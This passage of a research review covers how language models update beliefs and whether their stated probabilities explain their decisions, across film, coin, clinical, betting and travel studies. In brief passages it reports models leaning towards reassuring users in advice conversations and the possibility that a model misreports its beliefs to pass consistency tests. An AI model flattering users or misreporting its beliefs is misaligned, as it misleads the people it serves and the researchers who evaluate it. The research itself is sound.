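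GPT-5.4 mini, which answered without reasoning, used its beliefs well in the simplest games. Acting on its stated belief would have earned it more in only 8.5% of games with two actions, but in 28.1% of games with three. All three models became less consistent with Bayes' rule as the rounds went on, but the two that reasoned declined more slowly.

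## Tracking a user's type over fifty film ratings

Most conversations in the flight studies lasted five rounds. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, most of them at Meta, tracked a model's beliefs about a user over 50 turns in the film task of *BayesBench*, a set of four tests released in mid-2026. A simulated viewer rated one film per turn, and the researchers repeatedly asked the model which of four types the viewer belonged to and how many stars the viewer would give a film outside the sequence. Both questions had exact answers, so the researchers could measure separately how well the model identified the viewer's type and how well it predicted the rating.

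The experiment used seven open models from 2024: three Llama 3 models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, and four Qwen 2.5 models with 3, 7, 14 and 32 billion.

### Four types of viewer

The types come from MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings. Some people rate almost everything highly, which is easy to detect but reveals little about their taste. The researchers therefore subtracted each person's average rating before grouping people by the genres they liked. The four groups are fans of dark crime films and thrillers (12% of users), family and feel-good films (18%), mainstream blockbusters (28%), and arthouse films and classics (42%).

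The prompt lists each type's share of users and its average rating for each of the 50 films. Labels such as "Item_14" and "Feature D" replace the titles and genres, so the model can't rely on information about films from its training. The results were similar with the real titles.

The exact belief about the viewer follows from Bayes' rule:

probability of type k = share of type k × P(rating 1 | type k) × … × P(latest rating | type k) ÷ (the same product summed over all four types)

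Suppose the viewer gives the first film two stars, which the four types do 10, 40, 20 and 30% of the time. Multiplying these rates by the types' shares of 12, 18, 28 and 42% gives 0.012, 0.072, 0.056 and 0.126, which sum to 0.266. Dividing each product by that sum gives the types' new probabilities of 4.5, 27.1, 21.1 and 47.4%. After 20 real ratings, the exact calculation identifies the right type 82% of the time.

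The exact prediction for the new film is an average over the types:

P(r stars) = sum over types of (probability of type k × P(type k gives the new film r stars))

In the conversation, the model replies to each rating with its latest guess, such as "Profile 3". An exact updater would ignore these replies because they contain no evidence about the viewer. A language model may be influenced by them, since Gemma's stated beliefs in the flight task changed when Qiu and colleagues rewrote its earlier recommendations.

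### Cancelling the pull of a letter

The researchers measure the model's beliefs by the probabilities it assigns to the answer letters of multiple-choice questions. Models often assign a higher probability to one letter whatever it stands for, as Llama did in the matrix games. To correct for this, the researchers ask each question once for each option it has, moving every option along one place each time. Every option then appears once under every letter, and the researchers average its probabilities.

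The averaging works perfectly if each position adds a fixed amount to the probability of whatever stands there:

recorded probability = true probability + position offset

The recorded probabilities and the true ones each sum to 1, so the offsets sum to 0. A full rotation includes each offset once, so they cancel. This takes five runs for a five-option question, while trying every possible order would take 120.

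An option's letter can't shift the probability of an answer by a fixed amount when that probability is near 0 or 1. It more likely multiplies the odds. For example, a model might give heads a probability of 90% but have a bias that multiplies the odds of option A by four. The measured probability of heads would then be 97% when heads is option A and 69% when it is option B, for an average of 83%. Rotating the options would remove the preference for A but leave the estimate too close to 50%. A model that always answered "A" would average 50% and so look undecided.

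### Closer on the viewer, further off on the rating

The table gives the average total variation distance between each model's answers and the exact distributions, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Viewer's type | New film's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 61.4 | 28.1 |
| Llama 8B | 61.9 | 39.7 |
| Llama 70B | 45.4 | 53.0 |
| Qwen 3B | 61.3 | 36.7 |
| Qwen 7B | 55.8 | 49.8 |
| Qwen 14B | 51.4 | 56.5 |
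| Qwen 32B | 47.3 | 65.7 |

Larger models were generally better at identifying the viewer's type, though none was good at it. A model that always gave each type 25% would be 75 points away from the exact belief once that belief was certain, and closer in the early turns. The smallest models were about 61 points away, so they may have learned little from the ratings.

Within each family, the distance for the new film's rating grew with every increase in model size. Llama 3B was the most accurate model by this measure but among the worst at recognising the viewer.

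A likely reason is that after many ratings the exact belief about the type is often close to certain, so a model scores well by committing to the right type. But the exact prediction for a film stays spread out, because people with similar taste still rate the same film differently. Suppose the exact probabilities for one to five stars are 5, 10, 25, 35 and 25%, and two models answer as follows.

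| Answer | Probabilities for 1 to 5 stars (%) | Distance from exact | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 5, 10, 25, 35, 25 | 0 | 3.65 |
| Vague model | 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 25 | 3.00 |
| Confident model | 1.25, 1.25, 1.25, 95, 1.25 | 60 | 3.94 |

The confident model predicts the most likely rating, and its average is closer to the exact average, yet its distance is more than twice as large. These invented distances are close to those measured for Llama 3B and Qwen 32B. So the larger models may have made sensible guesses about the film but been far too sure of them. Token scoring, which can overstate a model's certainty, would add to the effect. The measured error in the average predicted rating generally fell or levelled off as the models saw more of the viewer's ratings.

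The researchers point out that the exact calculation also had more information than the models. It used each type's full distribution of ratings for every film, while the prompt gave only the averages. An average of three stars could mean that everyone of that type gives the film three, or that half give it one and half give it five. A five-star rating would rule out the type in the first case and support it in the second.

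The difference is larger for the new film. To stop models from copying the answer, the researchers left that film out of the lists, so the prompt doesn't include even an average rating for it. The exact calculation uses each type's ratings of the film, but a model has to estimate them from other films that share its feature labels. Even a model that had identified the viewer's type with certainty could therefore predict badly. This raises the distances in the last column, but it can't explain on its own why they grow with model size, because all seven models received the same prompt.

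### Writing the type into the prompt

The researchers next asked the model for the rating with a hint, a sentence naming the type the viewer most closely matches. They asked once for each of the four types and kept the answer for the type to which the model gave the highest probability.

Some models predicted better with the hint, but the gains were modest and uneven. The ordinary prompt already included an instruction to consider which profile fits best before predicting, so the hint mainly saved the models that step. Averaging all four answers, weighted by the model's belief in each type as in the exact formula, changed each model's average error by at most about 0.05 stars.

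### The direction and the size of an update

A simpler *BayesBench* task uses a coin with an unknown bias. The model sees 100 flips, and the exact probability of heads on the next one, starting from no knowledge of the coin, is

(1 + number of heads) ÷ (2 + number of flips)

After 75 heads in 100 flips, the probability of heads on the next flip is 74.5%. The message asking for the prediction includes the running totals, so the model doesn't need to count.

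The experiment used coins that land heads 25, 50 and 75% of the time. The models' estimates usually moved in the right direction, but often by the wrong amount. Small models tended to stay too close to 50%. Larger models distinguished the three coins more clearly, but their estimates often went too far towards 0 or 100%.

Both errors may partly come from the measurement. Averaging over the two letter orders pulls a model with a strong letter bias towards 50%. Token scoring can again overstate certainty, because a model that must answer with one letter does best by always choosing heads for a coin that lands heads 75% of the time. The task is therefore better evidence that larger models tell the coins apart than that they are overconfident.

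Other studies don't show a simple progression from updating too little to updating too much. Gupta, Corona and colleagues found in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) that models often start with a poor estimate of a coin's bias but then update it in broadly the right way. In Ilanyan and Jain's poker study, *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, Llama 3.1 70B gave too little weight to opponents' actions, though it is about the same size as the largest model in the coin task. Filbry and colleagues found both errors in newer models that answered without reasoning. These models often named the most likely protein correctly but gave it too much or too little probability.

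*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) compares how far the same scientific evidence moves different models. After 16 pieces of evidence, Qwen3 without reasoning had moved furthest towards the truth, enough to take a belief from 50% to about 73%. Claude Opus 5, a much stronger model, had moved least, enough to go from 50% to 58%. These figures can't show which model moved by the right amount, because there is no exact posterior to compare them with.

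Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, measured the size of updates in a way that avoids the single-letter problem. They asked models how many heads to expect in the next 100 tosses, then added 16 new tosses and asked again. Comparing the effects of old and new evidence gives the number of new tosses that the old evidence is worth:

worth of old evidence = number of new tosses × (effect of the old share of heads ÷ effect of the new share)

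An exact updater gives old and new tosses equal weight. If half of 64 old tosses and 75% of 16 new ones were heads, its estimated chance of heads should rise from 50% to about 55%. A model that counted the old evidence as only 20 tosses would rise to 61%, and one that counted it as 151 would rise only to 52%.

Across nine open models with 8 to 397 billion parameters and two ways of asking, 64 tosses had the effect of between 20 and 53 tosses when the prompt listed every outcome, and between 9 and 151 when it gave only the totals. The largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest. Replacing a user's history with a short summary could therefore make an assistant's belief much easier or much harder to change, even if its current recommendation stays the same.

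Reasoning largely fixed the problem. Three of the open models wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and answered from the total. They then treated 64 tosses as if they were 58 to 67, whether they saw a summary or the full list. Among current commercial models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 also came close to 64 in both cases, while GPT-6 Sol gave a summary 55 to 73% of the weight it gave the full list.

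### One prompt or many turns

A Bayesian belief depends on the evidence, not on how many messages the evidence is split across. *BayesBench* tested this with the coin task by either putting all the flips so far into one fresh prompt or sending one flip per turn, with the reply "Noted." after each. The format visibly changed small models' estimates, and the difference shrank as models grew.

The difference was largest for Qwen 3B, so the researchers tried intermediate versions with several flips in each message. The table shows the model's average error in percentage points.

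| Flips per message | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 26.4 | 18.2 | 15.8 | 15.3 | 17.7 | 21.5 | 18.2 |

Ignoring the evidence and always answering 50% would give an average error of roughly 17 points on these three coins. Qwen 3B did worse than that with one flip per message, and its best result was only slightly better.

The running totals were the same in every version, so the model's input included the count whenever it answered. Putting just two flips in each message reduced the error by 8 points, which suggests that the long string of tiny messages caused the problem, rather than conversation itself. The researchers found no such effect in their other conversational tasks, where each turn contains a complete piece of information. A round of the flight task, with three described flights and a choice, is more like one of those turns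 than a single coin flip.

### Watching a conversation or taking part

In the film and coin tasks, the model replies only with short labels. An assistant in conversation also reacts, reassures and asks questions, and its own words become part of its later input. *BayesBench* uses two tasks to test whether this changes the model's judgement. Neither task has an exact posterior, so *BayesBench* compares the models' answers with known labels.

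The social-judgment task uses 100 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers split each post into short facts. In the passive version, the model reads the facts one at a time. In the active version, a second copy of the model plays the poster and reveals the same facts in conversation, while the tested model replies as an adviser. After each fact, the researchers ask the tested model whether the poster was at fault, but do not keep the question in the conversation.

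Models that took part gave a lower probability that the person was at fault. The difference was largest early on, when most of the facts were background. It shrank in larger models as more damaging facts came out, but tended to persist in smaller ones. By the end, taking part had made the models less accurate about people who were at fault and more accurate about people who weren't. With the two groups weighted equally, the overall error changed little for most models and rose most clearly for Qwen 14B and 32B.

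In one case, a brewery worker took damaged cans home despite an explicit ban, then admitted feeling guilty. Llama 8B responded with reassurance and ended with a 6% probability that the worker was at fault. Llama 70B treated the admission as evidence and ended at 100%.

The passive instructions tell the model to judge, while the active ones tell it to hold a conversation, so some of the lean could come from the model's different role rather than from its participation. The active instructions also tell the model not to simply agree with the person, which should have reduced the lean. Only 14 of the 100 posts had a verdict against the writer, so the results for people at fault are based on few cases.

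The simulated users also differed in whether they blamed themselves, defended themselves or stayed neutral. This had little effect on the final verdicts but changed the advice. Models argued against the user's self-blame on 6 to 20% of turns with self-blaming users and on at most 5% with the others, although all these conversations were about people the forum had judged to be at fault.

In the medical triage task, the models judged how urgently 100 simulated patients needed care, on a four-level scale from routine to emergency. When patients described their symptoms accurately, taking part lowered the final probability of the correct level by 5 to 17 percentage points for five of the seven models. For Qwen 32B and Llama 70B, the difference was within the margin of error.

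Other simulated patients exaggerated, played down their symptoms or insisted on a diagnosis they had found online. By the middle of the conversation, the strongest models gave about 80% probability to the patient's true manner. As with the film types, inferring the manner didn't reliably improve the judgement that depended on it, but writing the inferred manner into the prompt reduced the error in that judgement for several medium and large models.

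Larger models also rated middling cases as more extreme than they were. They recognised emergencies almost perfectly, but models of every size mistook patients who needed same-day care for emergencies, in 54 to 95% of such cases depending on the model.

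## Testing whether a stated probability explains the decision

A model can state a sensible probability and still decide on some other basis. Probes can help check for this, but companies rarely give outside researchers access to the activations of their commercial models. Several recent studies use only outputs. They collect a stated probability and a decision for each of many cases, then compare the two.

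### Two conditions that assume nothing about the model's goals

In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) describe a patient to a model and ask how likely a disease is. In a separate conversation, they give the same description and ask for a diagnosis, so the stated number cannot influence the decision. They know whether each patient had the disease but don't tell the model.

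A single stated probability and diagnosis can't show that a model is inconsistent. A model that states a 20% chance of disease and diagnoses it anyway may be treating a missed disease as much worse than a false alarm. The researchers therefore look for two patterns across many patients.

They call one of them sufficiency. The stated probability must contain everything the model knows about the outcome that shows in its decision. For a decision a, a stated probability p and a true state θ (ill or healthy), this means

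P(a | p, θ) = P(a | p)

Suppose a model states 30% for 100 patients, of whom 30 are ill, and diagnoses the disease in 40 of the 100.

| | Ill among the 40 diagnosed | Ill among the other 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency holds | 12 (30%) | 18 (30%) |
| Sufficiency fails | 20 (50%) | 10 (17%) |

In the bottom row, the model could partly tell the ill patients from the healthy ones, but gave them all the same probability. Sufficiency doesn't require that probability to be calibrated. If 50 of the 100 patients were ill, sufficiency would still hold as long as half of each group were ill.

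The other condition is monotonicity, which requires decisions to shift systematically as the stated probability changes. Let d be how much more valuable an action is when the patient is ill than when the patient is healthy, and let q(p) be the share of cases with stated probability p in which the model takes that action. For any p lower than p′,

sum over actions of q(p) × d ≤ sum over actions of q(p′) × d

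Suppose d is 0 for ruling the disease out, 0.5 for declining to decide and 1 for diagnosing it.

| Stated probability | Rules out | Declines | Diagnoses | Average d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 15% | 5% | 0.125 |
| 50% | 30% | 40% | 30% | 0.5 |
| 80% | 5% | 15% | 80% | 0.875 |

The average rises, so this model passes. The researchers don't know the real values of d, so they search for any values that make the average rise, and the model fails only if none exist. With two actions, a model that diagnosed 10%, then 60%, then 40% of patients as its stated probability rose would fail, because no values of d would make the average rise at both steps.

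Neither condition requires the researchers to know the model's goals. The expected value of an action is

p × (value if ill) + (1 − p) × (value if healthy)

The probability p determines the expected value of every action, whatever rewards the model assigns to outcomes. If the model acts on p, its decisions for two patients with the same p can differ only by chance. The proof also covers agents that don't always choose the best action, including those that follow the exp(β × reward) rule described earlier.

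The argument assumes that an action's value depends only on the action and whether the patient is ill. Without this assumption, one could explain any behaviour by inventing a separate goal for each patient. But an honest model might break the assumption by treating a missed disease as worse in a younger patient. If its probabilities were also too high for one age group and too low for another, it would fail sufficiency despite being honest.

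Yamin and colleagues proved that if both conditions hold, the model behaves exactly like some near-rational agent that holds the stated beliefs. Sufficiency alone isn't enough, because an agent that reported random numbers and chose at random would satisfy it. Passing both conditions still doesn't prove that the model holds the beliefs, and the researchers note that a sophisticated model could misreport its beliefs and pass. The test is also lenient because it assumes nothing about the model's goals. A model that diagnosed fewer patients as its stated probability of disease rose would pass monotonicity, because its choices would be consistent with a goal of diagnosing healthy people.

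### The size of the violations in four clinical settings

The researchers used real records for structural heart disease and diabetes. For fever and for colic in crying infants, they generated cases from probability models that a paediatric expert had built. They tested GPT-5 (with minimal and with high reasoning), DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout on 200 cases per setting, running each case five times per model.

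The researchers measured violations of sufficiency by training a statistical program to predict the true state from the stated probability, then adding the model's decision as an input. The table shows the percentage by which adding the decision reduced the squared prediction error. Llama's diabetes figure is calculated from the published averages.

| Model | Heart disease | Crying | Fever | Diabetes | Average |
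|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 18.4 | 6.3 | −0.1 | 0.0 | 6.2 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 9.9 | 6.9 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 4.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.4 | −3.5 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 5.1 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 14.6 | 11.1 | 5.0 | 30.1 | 15.2 |

The researchers describe the discrepancies as small for the strongest models. That is fair for fever and diabetes but less so for heart disease, where DeepSeek-R1 did worse than Llama. A 5% reduction is also larger than it sounds. In the example of 100 patients, it would mean that about 43% of the diagnosed patients were ill, compared with 22% of the others. The failing row of that example corresponds to a 12.7% reduction.

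A model can score zero simply because it makes the same decision for nearly every patient, so the decision can't add any information. This may explain GPT-5's zero for diabetes with minimal reasoning, since its decisions there also showed no clear shift with the stated probability.

A more sensitive statistical test found violations in all 16 combinations of model and setting. The test may overstate the violations because five answers about one patient share the same outcome and can be mistaken for independent evidence. The researchers describe a safeguard against this only for the prediction method.

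The results fit monotonicity better. Decisions clearly shifted with the stated probability in nine of the 16 combinations, and in six more the results were compatible with no shift in some part of the range. Only Llama's fever decisions violated the condition, and the violation was slight. A stated probability can strongly predict a decision and still omit much of the information the model has. Llama's decisions about crying infants followed its stated probabilities more closely than decisions in any other combination did, yet they also contained a good deal of information that the probabilities lacked.

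Random variation probably accounts for some of the sufficiency violations. When the researchers repeated a probability question, the answers for the same patient typically varied by about 10 percentage points. The decision came from a separate conversation, so it is a second noisy reading of the same patient. Adding a second reading improves a prediction even if the model in each conversation acted perfectly on its belief at the time.

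### One hidden number behind sixteen answers

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, published in September 2026, deals with this noise by treating every answer as an imperfect measurement of one underlying belief. The researchers put 16 questions to nine models about each of 500 cases in three settings:

- whether a person in a US health survey has chronic kidney disease
- whether a certain player is a werewolf in Werewolf, a game of hidden roles and persuasion
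- whether one version of a social-science survey experiment produced a higher average answer than another

Three of the questions ask how likely the fact is, each in a different format: a number, a five-step verbal scale or a choice of five ranges. The other 13 ask for a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to screen the patient. One decision question gives no rule, and the other 12 express four rules in three wordings each. For example, one rule can be worded as an instruction to act if the probability is at least 33.3%, as a statement that missing a true case is twice as bad as a false alarm, or as a bet that gains 2 points if the fact is true and loses 1 point if it is false. All three wordings give the same rule, because the break-even probability in the second and third is 1 ÷ (1 + 2), or 33.3%.

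The researchers then fitted one hidden number z per case, between 0 and 1, to represent the model's degree of belief. For a yes-or-no question they assumed that

log odds of "yes" = α + β × (log odds of z)

They fitted α and β separately for each question and required β to be positive, so a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. For example, with α = 1.39 and β = 2, a model would say yes 20% of the time when z is 20%, 50% when z is 33.3%, and 80% when z is 50%.

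In the main test, the researchers used cases that they had not used for fitting. They estimated z from the three likelihood answers and used it to predict all 13 decisions. They also estimated z from the decisions and used it to predict the likelihood answers. They scored the predictions by concordance, the share of pairs of cases ranked in the right order, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The nine models were Gemma 3 with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B, DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-5, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra. Scores broadly rose with general capability. The strongest models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and the weaker ones scored much lower. Giving each case a second hidden number did not improve the predictions, so one number was enough for these tasks.

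For the best models, the stated probability measured the hidden number well. As noted earlier, it retained over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers together. The researchers calculated this share from how far each concordance exceeded 0.5. For example, if the other answers together gave a concordance of 0.90 and the stated probability alone gave 0.86, the share would be 0.36 ÷ 0.40, or 90%.

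The study also checked sufficiency using the hidden number in place of a single stated probability. Violations for highly capable models averaged under 5%, but this measure is scaled to how common the outcome was, so the figure isn't comparable with the percentages in the clinical table. This version of the test is easier to pass because the researchers estimated the hidden number partly from the decisions themselves.

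A model can have high concordance without following its instructions. Because α and β differ between questions, a model that consistently applies the wrong threshold can still fit well. Weaker models often needed a stronger belief to accept a bet than to act under an equivalent rule worded differently. Such a model might state 60%, refuse a bet worth taking at anything above 33.3%, and still be easy to predict. GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to the instructed thresholds and showed little difference between wordings.

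If a test asks for the belief and the decision in separate conversations, and the model reasons afresh in each, the test may compare the decision with a somewhat different belief from the one that produced it. In a further experiment, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 each wrote several pieces of reasoning about the same case, and the researchers asked for a probability several times after each piece. About half the variation in the probabilities for a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Stated probabilities and decisions also generally predicted each other better when they followed the same reasoning.

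### Bets against the stated belief

*Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) found much less agreement between models' beliefs and actions. The study covered Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Mistral Small, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro.

In the main experiment, they asked for the probability of a future event, using 366 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. In a separate prompt they gave the market's probability and asked the model to bet some of its $100. A model should bet on "yes" if its own probability p is above the market's probability m. If it is maximising the logarithm of its wealth, it should stake the share

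(p − m) ÷ (1 − m)

With a belief of 55.4% and a market at 45.4%, that is $18.30.

Each model bet on the side implied by its stated belief at most 79% of the time, and some, including the GPT models, often chose the wrong side in most of their bets. Inability to do the calculation doesn't explain this for most models, because every model except Gemma 2 9B always chose the right side in a warm-up with a fair coin and a mispriced market.

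However, only the betting prompt included the market's probability, and it told the model to form its own estimate before betting. At least 100 people had forecast each question, so a sensible model should move its estimate towards the market's probability. That would justify a smaller bet, but it can't by itself move the estimate to the other side of the market's probability.

The researchers ran the bets under two different goals, and the sides each model chose under one goal had a correlation of about 0.9 with those it chose under the other. If the models had picked sides by chance when their beliefs were close to the market's, their choices would not have been this stable. The models must have formed a different judgement in the betting prompt, or followed a betting habit such as backing the side that the market favoured.

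In another experiment, Pal and colleagues told the models that their answers were wrong and recorded whether the models changed them. A consistent model should defend its confident answers more often. The researchers scored this consistency from −1 to 1, where 1 means that the rate of defending an answer always rises with confidence. When confidence was measured by token probabilities, GPT-4o scored 0.84 and GPT-4o mini 0.88, but the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 0.44.

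Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.04 by the same method. When the researchers measured its confidence by how often 100 repeated answers agreed, it scored 0.59. Both calculations used the same responses to the challenges, so most of Llama's apparent inconsistency came from how the researchers measured its confidence.

In a third experiment, models could use a search tool to answer trivia questions. Most models searched somewhat more often when they were less confident, but for some combinations of model and confidence measure, confidence and searching were almost unrelated.

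### Model strength, task or test

No model appears in more than one of these three studies, so differences between their main results could be due to the models, the tests, or both. Comparisons within each study are more useful.

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* reports that coherence clearly rose with capability across nine models given the same test. Pal and colleagues found a weaker pattern, with consistency correlating on average at 0.51 with task performance and 0.17 with calibration. They concluded that acting on a belief is a largely separate ability. But with seven models at most, a single correlation would need to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant, so they had too few models to rule out the trend in the larger comparison.

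The amount left out also varied by task. GPT-5 with high reasoning left out five times as much in the heart disease setting as in the fever setting, by the measure in the clinical table.

The tests probably differ most in what they count as a failure. The clinical and hidden-number tests allow any stable goal or threshold, while the betting test gives the model a goal and counts every bet that doesn't serve it as a failure. To pass the betting test, the model must keep the same belief when stakes are introduced and apply the goal correctly.

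Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, measured those two steps separately in six small models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families. One of their cases is a student who may drop out. Unnecessary support costs 100 and failing to help a student who then drops out costs 1,000, so the model should offer support if the probability of dropping out is at least

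100 ÷ (100 + 1,000) = 9.1%

A model that states 20% and withholds support has applied the costs wrongly. If its stated probability drops from 20% to 5% after it sees the costs, it has changed its belief without new evidence. The small models made both errors. The researchers then trained these models on the probabilities the models had originally stated, each paired with the action it implied. This made the models much more coherent, and the improvement often carried over to subjects and wordings absent from the training. Applying a belief to a decision is therefore partly a skill that even small models can learn.

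*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) gives another example of models failing to apply a goal. Models could decline a question and faced penalties for wrong answers. Their stated confidence was often informative enough to show when declining was the better choice, but they kept answering. A model that always answers would incur heavy penalties but still pass the sufficiency test, because a decision that never varies contains no information.

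A stated number can also follow decisions closely without being a good estimate of the truth. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had four models without reasoning answer a question, state their confidence, and then decide whether to give the answer to a user. The stated confidence predicted whether the model would commit to its answer better than it predicted whether the answer was right, so such a number could do very well on monotonicity.

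### From yes-or-no facts to preference scales

All the clinical and hidden-number tests concern a fact that is either true or false. Wilder argues in *Do LLMs have beliefs?* that strong models come close to satisfying the conditions on such tasks, but that researchers still need to test more complicated ones. A user's preferences are more complicated because each scale has five levels and a choice depends on several scales at once.

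The general proofs allow any number of possible states, so they still apply to the 624 reward functions of the flight task, but some of the practical methods don't. Researchers sorted probabilities of a disease into rising groups, but they can't do the same with beliefs about price, duration and stops, which have no single order. Using one hidden number per case would also be insufficient, because predicting flight choices requires at least an average weight for each feature.

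There is some evidence that the link is weaker when there are more possible states. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* used a grid world with 142 possible states. As gpt-oss 20B reasoned, its stated beliefs became more certain around the time it settled on a move, but individual changes in those beliefs did not consistently explain changes in the move it preferred. The paper describes three failures in which the model correctly reported that a direction was blocked but moved that way anyway.

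For a flight assistant, sufficiency would mean that

P(pick | stated distribution, flights, true preference) = P(pick | stated distribution, flights)

The flights must appear on both sides because, unlike the three possible diagnoses, they change from one choice to the next. Suppose a model gives the same distribution over price preferences in 100 conversations, and 40 of the users actually prefer cheap flights. The model then chooses between two flights that differ only in price, and picks the cheap one in 50 conversations. If the distribution contains all the model's information about the users' preferences, about 20 of those 50 users should prefer cheap flights. If 35 do, the model had information about the users that its distribution didn't include.

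Few conversations would produce exactly the same 20 probabilities. A researcher could instead use the prediction method, predicting each user's true price level from the stated distribution and the flights, then adding the model's pick to see whether the error falls. The flight task's simulated users would suit this test well because their true preferences are known. The Bayesian-trained Qwen 2.5 7B would almost certainly fail the test, because its picks suited users far better than its stated preferences did.

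Monotonicity can be stricter here than in the clinical test, because the assistant's goal is known: it should pick the flight with the highest expected reward for the user. In the example from the start, flight D's expected reward exceeded flight C's by 0.42 after turn 1 and by only 0.08 after turn 2. If the model states those beliefs, it should recommend D no more often after turn 2 than after turn 1. In general, for two stated beliefs and the same pair of flights,

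(change in the probability of picking D) × (change in D's lead over C) ≥ 0

A model that went from picking D 60% of the time to 80% would give 0.2 × (−0.34), or about −0.07, and fail.

Even an honest assistant could fail sufficiency on preference scales. If it picks the flight most likely to be the user's favourite, it may use connections between features, which separate scales can't record. Rounded percentages and token scores concentrated on one level would also cause failures, because they would give the same stated distribution to users the model can tell apart.

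A model could pass this test even if its percentages were inaccurate. If it exaggerated all its beliefs in the same way, it would satisfy sufficiency as long as different beliefs still produced different numbers, so researchers would also need to compare its stated distribution with an exact posterior. With real customers, researchers have neither the posterior nor the true preference. The nearest substitute for the true preference is the flight the customer goes on to choose, and researchers would then test whether the model's pick helps predict that choice after accounting for the model's stated distribution.

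## How wording and repetition change the stated numbers

Comparing a model's stated probabilities with its choices means little if the model would state different probabilities when asked again. An exact updater gives the same distribution for the same evidence, regardless of its wording or order, but language models are only partly consistent in this way.

### Asking the same question twice

*Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* measures how consistently models estimate travel preferences when given the same prompt repeatedly. The prompt gives a traveller's age, education and departure airport and lists 300 US airports. The model then states the probability that the traveller will choose each destination. The researchers tested nine open models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, mainly Llama 3.3 70B, and sent each prompt up to 20 times in separate calls.

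They first compared the five most likely destination airports in pairs of answers. They scored each pair by dividing the number of airports on both lists by the number on at least one list, so two lists that share four of their five airports score 4 ÷ 6, or 0.67. The average score was 0.72, and 36 of 74 pairs had identical top fives. The top five airports held only about 60% of the probability, and the rest varied more from call to call.

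The researchers also used Jensen-Shannon divergence, which reaches 0.69 when two distributions have no destination in common. If two answers agree except for a share of probability that they place on entirely different destinations, the divergence is 0.69 times that share. The last column below converts each result into that share. The first row averages the paper's figures for repeated calls.

| What changed | Divergence | Equivalent share of probability |
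|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.10 | 15% |
| Season | 0.10 | 14% |
| Description of the traveller added | 0.13 | 19% |
| Traveller's education | 0.26 | 38% |
| Regional airport or large hub | 0.31 | 45% |
| Traveller's age | 0.33 | 48% |
| Llama 70B or Llama 405B | 0.36 | 52% |
| Llama 8B or Llama 405B | 0.50 | 72% |

A traveller's age, education and home airport are evidence about where they want to go, so a good model's answer should depend on them. The table can't show whether the answer changed by the right amount. Changing the season or adding a description changed the answer only slightly more than repeating the same question did, so random variation may explain much of those two results.

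Five rewordings of the prompt and 15 reshufflings of the airport list are a purer test of wording. They typically changed the paper's summary measures by about 10%. Those measures describe the shape of a distribution, such as how many destinations it covers, so they could stay steady even if probability moved from one airport to another.

A model can give similar numbers each time and still be wrong, and the researchers had no data on real travellers to check the numbers against. Llama 70B and Llama 405B named the same most likely destination for only 30% of the traveller descriptions, so at least one of them must often be wrong. The most repeatable answers in the study were also the least informative. Llama 70B was asked 300 times to name a single destination from Indianapolis, and it named Chicago O'Hare every time. Those answers, treated as a distribution, would mean that every traveller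 goes to O'Hare, but the distributions the same model wrote out covered about 35 airports. Averaging repeated answers reduces random variation but leaves any error that all the answers share.

### Fact or hearsay

In the travel study, models state one distribution at a time. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) measures how far a single new sentence moves a probability. Each item has a short scene, a statement to judge, and two new sentences, one supporting the statement and one weakening it. The model gives its probability before and after the new sentence in separate conversations. The prompt introduces the sentence with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that".

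Jhang tested 13 models, two of them in two set-ups, on 120 or 240 scenes, and defined the movement as

movement = (probability after the supporting sentence − probability after the weakening one) ÷ 2

GPT-6.1 Sol's stated probability rose by 25.9 points on average after supporting sentences and fell by 24.7 after weakening ones. Averaging the two gives a movement of 25.3 points and cancels out the starting probability. In all 15 set-ups, the stated probability moved in the right direction on average, by 16 to 29 points. Individual answers were less dependable. OLMo-2 7B left its number unchanged after 29% of the sentences. When Qwen3 8B answered an identical prompt twice, its two numbers differed by 9.6 points on average, compared with 2.3 for GPT-6.1 Sol.

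Presenting the sentence as hearsay reduced the movement by 2 to 9 points in 13 of the 15 set-ups. It had no clear effect on gpt-oss-120b or Qwen3.5 4B. Some reduction is sensible, because a report may be false. Suppose a statement is 90% likely if a certain fact holds and 40% likely if it doesn't, and the fact has a 20% chance of holding. The statement then starts at 50%. Learning the fact should raise it to 90%, while a report that makes the fact 80% likely should raise it to

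0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80%

Hearsay should lower the statement's probability below 50% only if it makes the reported fact less likely than before. Yet in all seven set-ups where Jhang compared the rates, hearsay made models move their probabilities in the wrong direction more often. For OLMo-2 7B, the rate rose from 16% to 22% of sentences. In one item about college football players, Gemma 4 26B lowered its probability from 80% to 0% when told that the players were all 10 years old, but raised it to 100% when told that "someone said" so. Jhang suggests that "someone said" can imply that the speaker doubts the claim.

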